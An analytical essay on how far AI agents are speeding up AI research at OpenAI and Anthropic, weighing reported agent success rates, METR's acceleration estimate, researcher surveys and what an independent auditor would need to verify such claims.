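In September OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged whether it had succeeded. The definition has no minimum success rate, so a system that completes such tasks only occasionally could meet it.

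OpenAI's update in November gave success rates for work that agents finish on their own. From March to October the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. On tasks of about a working day, then, agents still needed help or failed nearly two times in three. The rates also varied greatly with the kind of work, as OpenAI and the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) report:

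| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Agents do most of their work in the building phase, where they also have some of their lowest success rates. People evidently use agents for this code anyway and step in when they go wrong, so it is too simple to say that people now have the ideas and AI builds them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

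OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March may be partly due to easier tasks. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder problems of the same length, and the success rate would then understate the improvement.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, has used OpenAI's data to argue that agents are improving much more slowly in real research than on benchmarks. In September, he interpreted OpenAI's chart as showing no growth in the length of task its agents could handle (*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*). OpenAI then published a longer series with a revised method, and he now finds slow growth from June to October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's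 benchmark would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap.

Requests that no agent could complete also make the 80 per cent standard much harder to meet. If one request in six were too vague to carry out or ran into a broken tool, no agent could succeed on more than 83 per cent of requests. To reach 80 per cent overall, an agent would have to complete 96 per cent of the workable ones. Only very short tasks would meet the standard, however much the agent improved on long ones. This may be why the task length at which agents met the 80 per cent standard grew slowly while success on tasks of two to four hours doubled. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow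 for vague requests and broken tools, but nobody outside the company knows how common they are.

The two measurements are useful for different purposes. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know when it is reliable, and Naam's low figures are a good reason for caution. But an agent that succeeds half the time can still save a researcher hours if she can recognise failures quickly.

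### Who had the ideas

The clearest evidence from inside a company that people propose the ideas and AI implements them comes from OpenAI's November update. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central, though models had helped to implement them.

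The answers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, were less clear-cut. Pretraining researchers said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Infobae reports that another had the main idea himself, but it only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

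It is hard to say how much changed between the two models, because the evidence is a small group's recollections and credit for a shared idea is difficult to divide. People may remember their own contributions better than a machine's. Human colleagues also routinely make suggestions that get each other's ideas to work, and Li and Chen's reconstructed projects showed how much an idea can change during research. If such exchanges become common, it will be harder to distinguish proposing an idea from implementing it. OpenAI did not identify any of the ideas as a new architecture.

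### How fast the models improve

Anthropic's assessments of progress are much more modest than its staff's estimates of their productivity. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, Anthropic reported some acceleration but found no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, gives the card's estimate of the acceleration as at least 1.5 times (Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate in a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

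METR published an independent estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the estimate in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

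METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled, which is the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 3/1.4, or about 2.1.

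Anthropic would therefore be close to a threshold that requires AI by itself to double the pace, and may or may not have crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, thinks the company seems to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

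METR's estimate has weaknesses, several of which METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with the most capable models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding can be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

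OpenAI's figures show much less change. The Russian article reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI's figure for the whole field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 1.17 times as high, and the scores come from different organisations and cover different periods, so the difference is hardly evidence of acceleration.

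### Eleven times the agents, slightly faster progress

Agent activity can easily rise a lot while the rate of progress rises only a little. OpenAI's agents did about 0.5 workdays of work per researcher per day in May and 5.7 in October, an elevenfold increase that is so large mainly because the starting figure was so small. If, for illustration, an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a researcher's, each researcher's labour, including the agents' help, rises from 1.05 to 1.57 workdays per day, or 1.5 times. If compute stays the same and counts as much as labour, progress speeds up by √1.5, or about 1.2 times.

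OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. These answers allow a rough estimate without assuming the value of an agent's day.

Let g be the factor by which agents raise a team's progress. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff is as good as a full team without agents, then

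g × √0.6 = 1, so g ≈ 1.3

The answer about compute gives g × √0.7 = 1, so g is about 1.2. These values are far below the multiples that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, although the respondents clearly value their agents highly. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

The estimate of g is only as reliable as the answers used to calculate it. The trade was hypothetical, and someone asked about losing 40 per cent of a team may imagine losing its least productive members. The formula also assumes that agents help a small team as much as a large one. But researchers may find it easier to answer sensibly about a trade than about working without AI, since they know what it is like to be short of staff or chips.

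Slow steps such as code review also limit the gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. OpenAI reports that testing experimental tools now takes one day instead of several, but other steps may still delay a project.

Timing could hide an effect as well. Agent use took off in the summer of 2026, and a model that benefits from it may appear months later. OpenAI's average of 16.4 points a year covers about 15 months. The models could have improved at 14 points a year for the first 12 months and at 26 for the last three, and the average would be the same:

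(12 × 14 + 3 × 26) / 15 = 16.4

OpenAI's modest average is therefore compatible with no acceleration, and also with a recent one of nearly twofold.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

The public currently depends on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases "patchy" and "voluntary". Given the underlying records, an auditor could check most of the figures in the table above with fairly little effort.

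For the R&D Automation Index, the auditor would draw pieces of work at random, including abandoned ones, and have people from outside the company rate them without knowing the date or the model's rating. About 300 pieces would be enough to estimate a share of 26 per cent to within five percentage points (1.96² × 0.26 × 0.74 / 0.05²). A second sample from February would show whether the grader had treated both months alike. The auditor should also rate a fixed list of tasks in each period, so that new work for agents is not mistaken for work they have taken over from people.

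To check claims about experiments and progress, the auditor would need monthly records of staff and compute, with the compute divided among agents, experiments and final training runs. Data from a single week would not be enough. Anthropic's published split of research compute between safety and other work, for example, covers only one week in July, when safety received about 6 per cent.

The auditor would also need dated scores for every internal model, including unreleased and failed ones. METR's estimate rose above the system card's when METR added unreleased models, so whoever selects the models can influence the result. The tests should include some that the company has never used to guide its training.

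In November, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and proposed that the industry use this measure to pace development, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity is hard to improve by adjusting a model to a few test questions. But the test text has to stay the same and stay out of the training data, and a bigger training run improves perplexity even without better ideas. An auditor would have to know the compute behind each model to tell how much of an improvement came from better ideas. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements from post-training.

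The hardest question is how much AI contributed. A company could keep a record of every change to its main training recipe, noting who proposed it, who built it and how much compute it saved in a controlled test. This would replace researchers' memories of who had which idea, and it could show whether agents mostly find small gains. The record should include conversations like those between OpenAI's researchers and Codex, because they may be the only evidence of where an idea began.

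Anthropic gave METR a good deal of this. The data included internal benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, agent spending and the attribution of progress to particular employees, and METR also held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove anything from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argues that a full account of what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

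This concern is reasonable for the details of training methods, but it means readers have to take METR's word for its most important conclusions. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. A second auditor with the same access could check those conclusions and publish only whether it agreed. Anthropic's plans would allow this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company intends to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own employees have.
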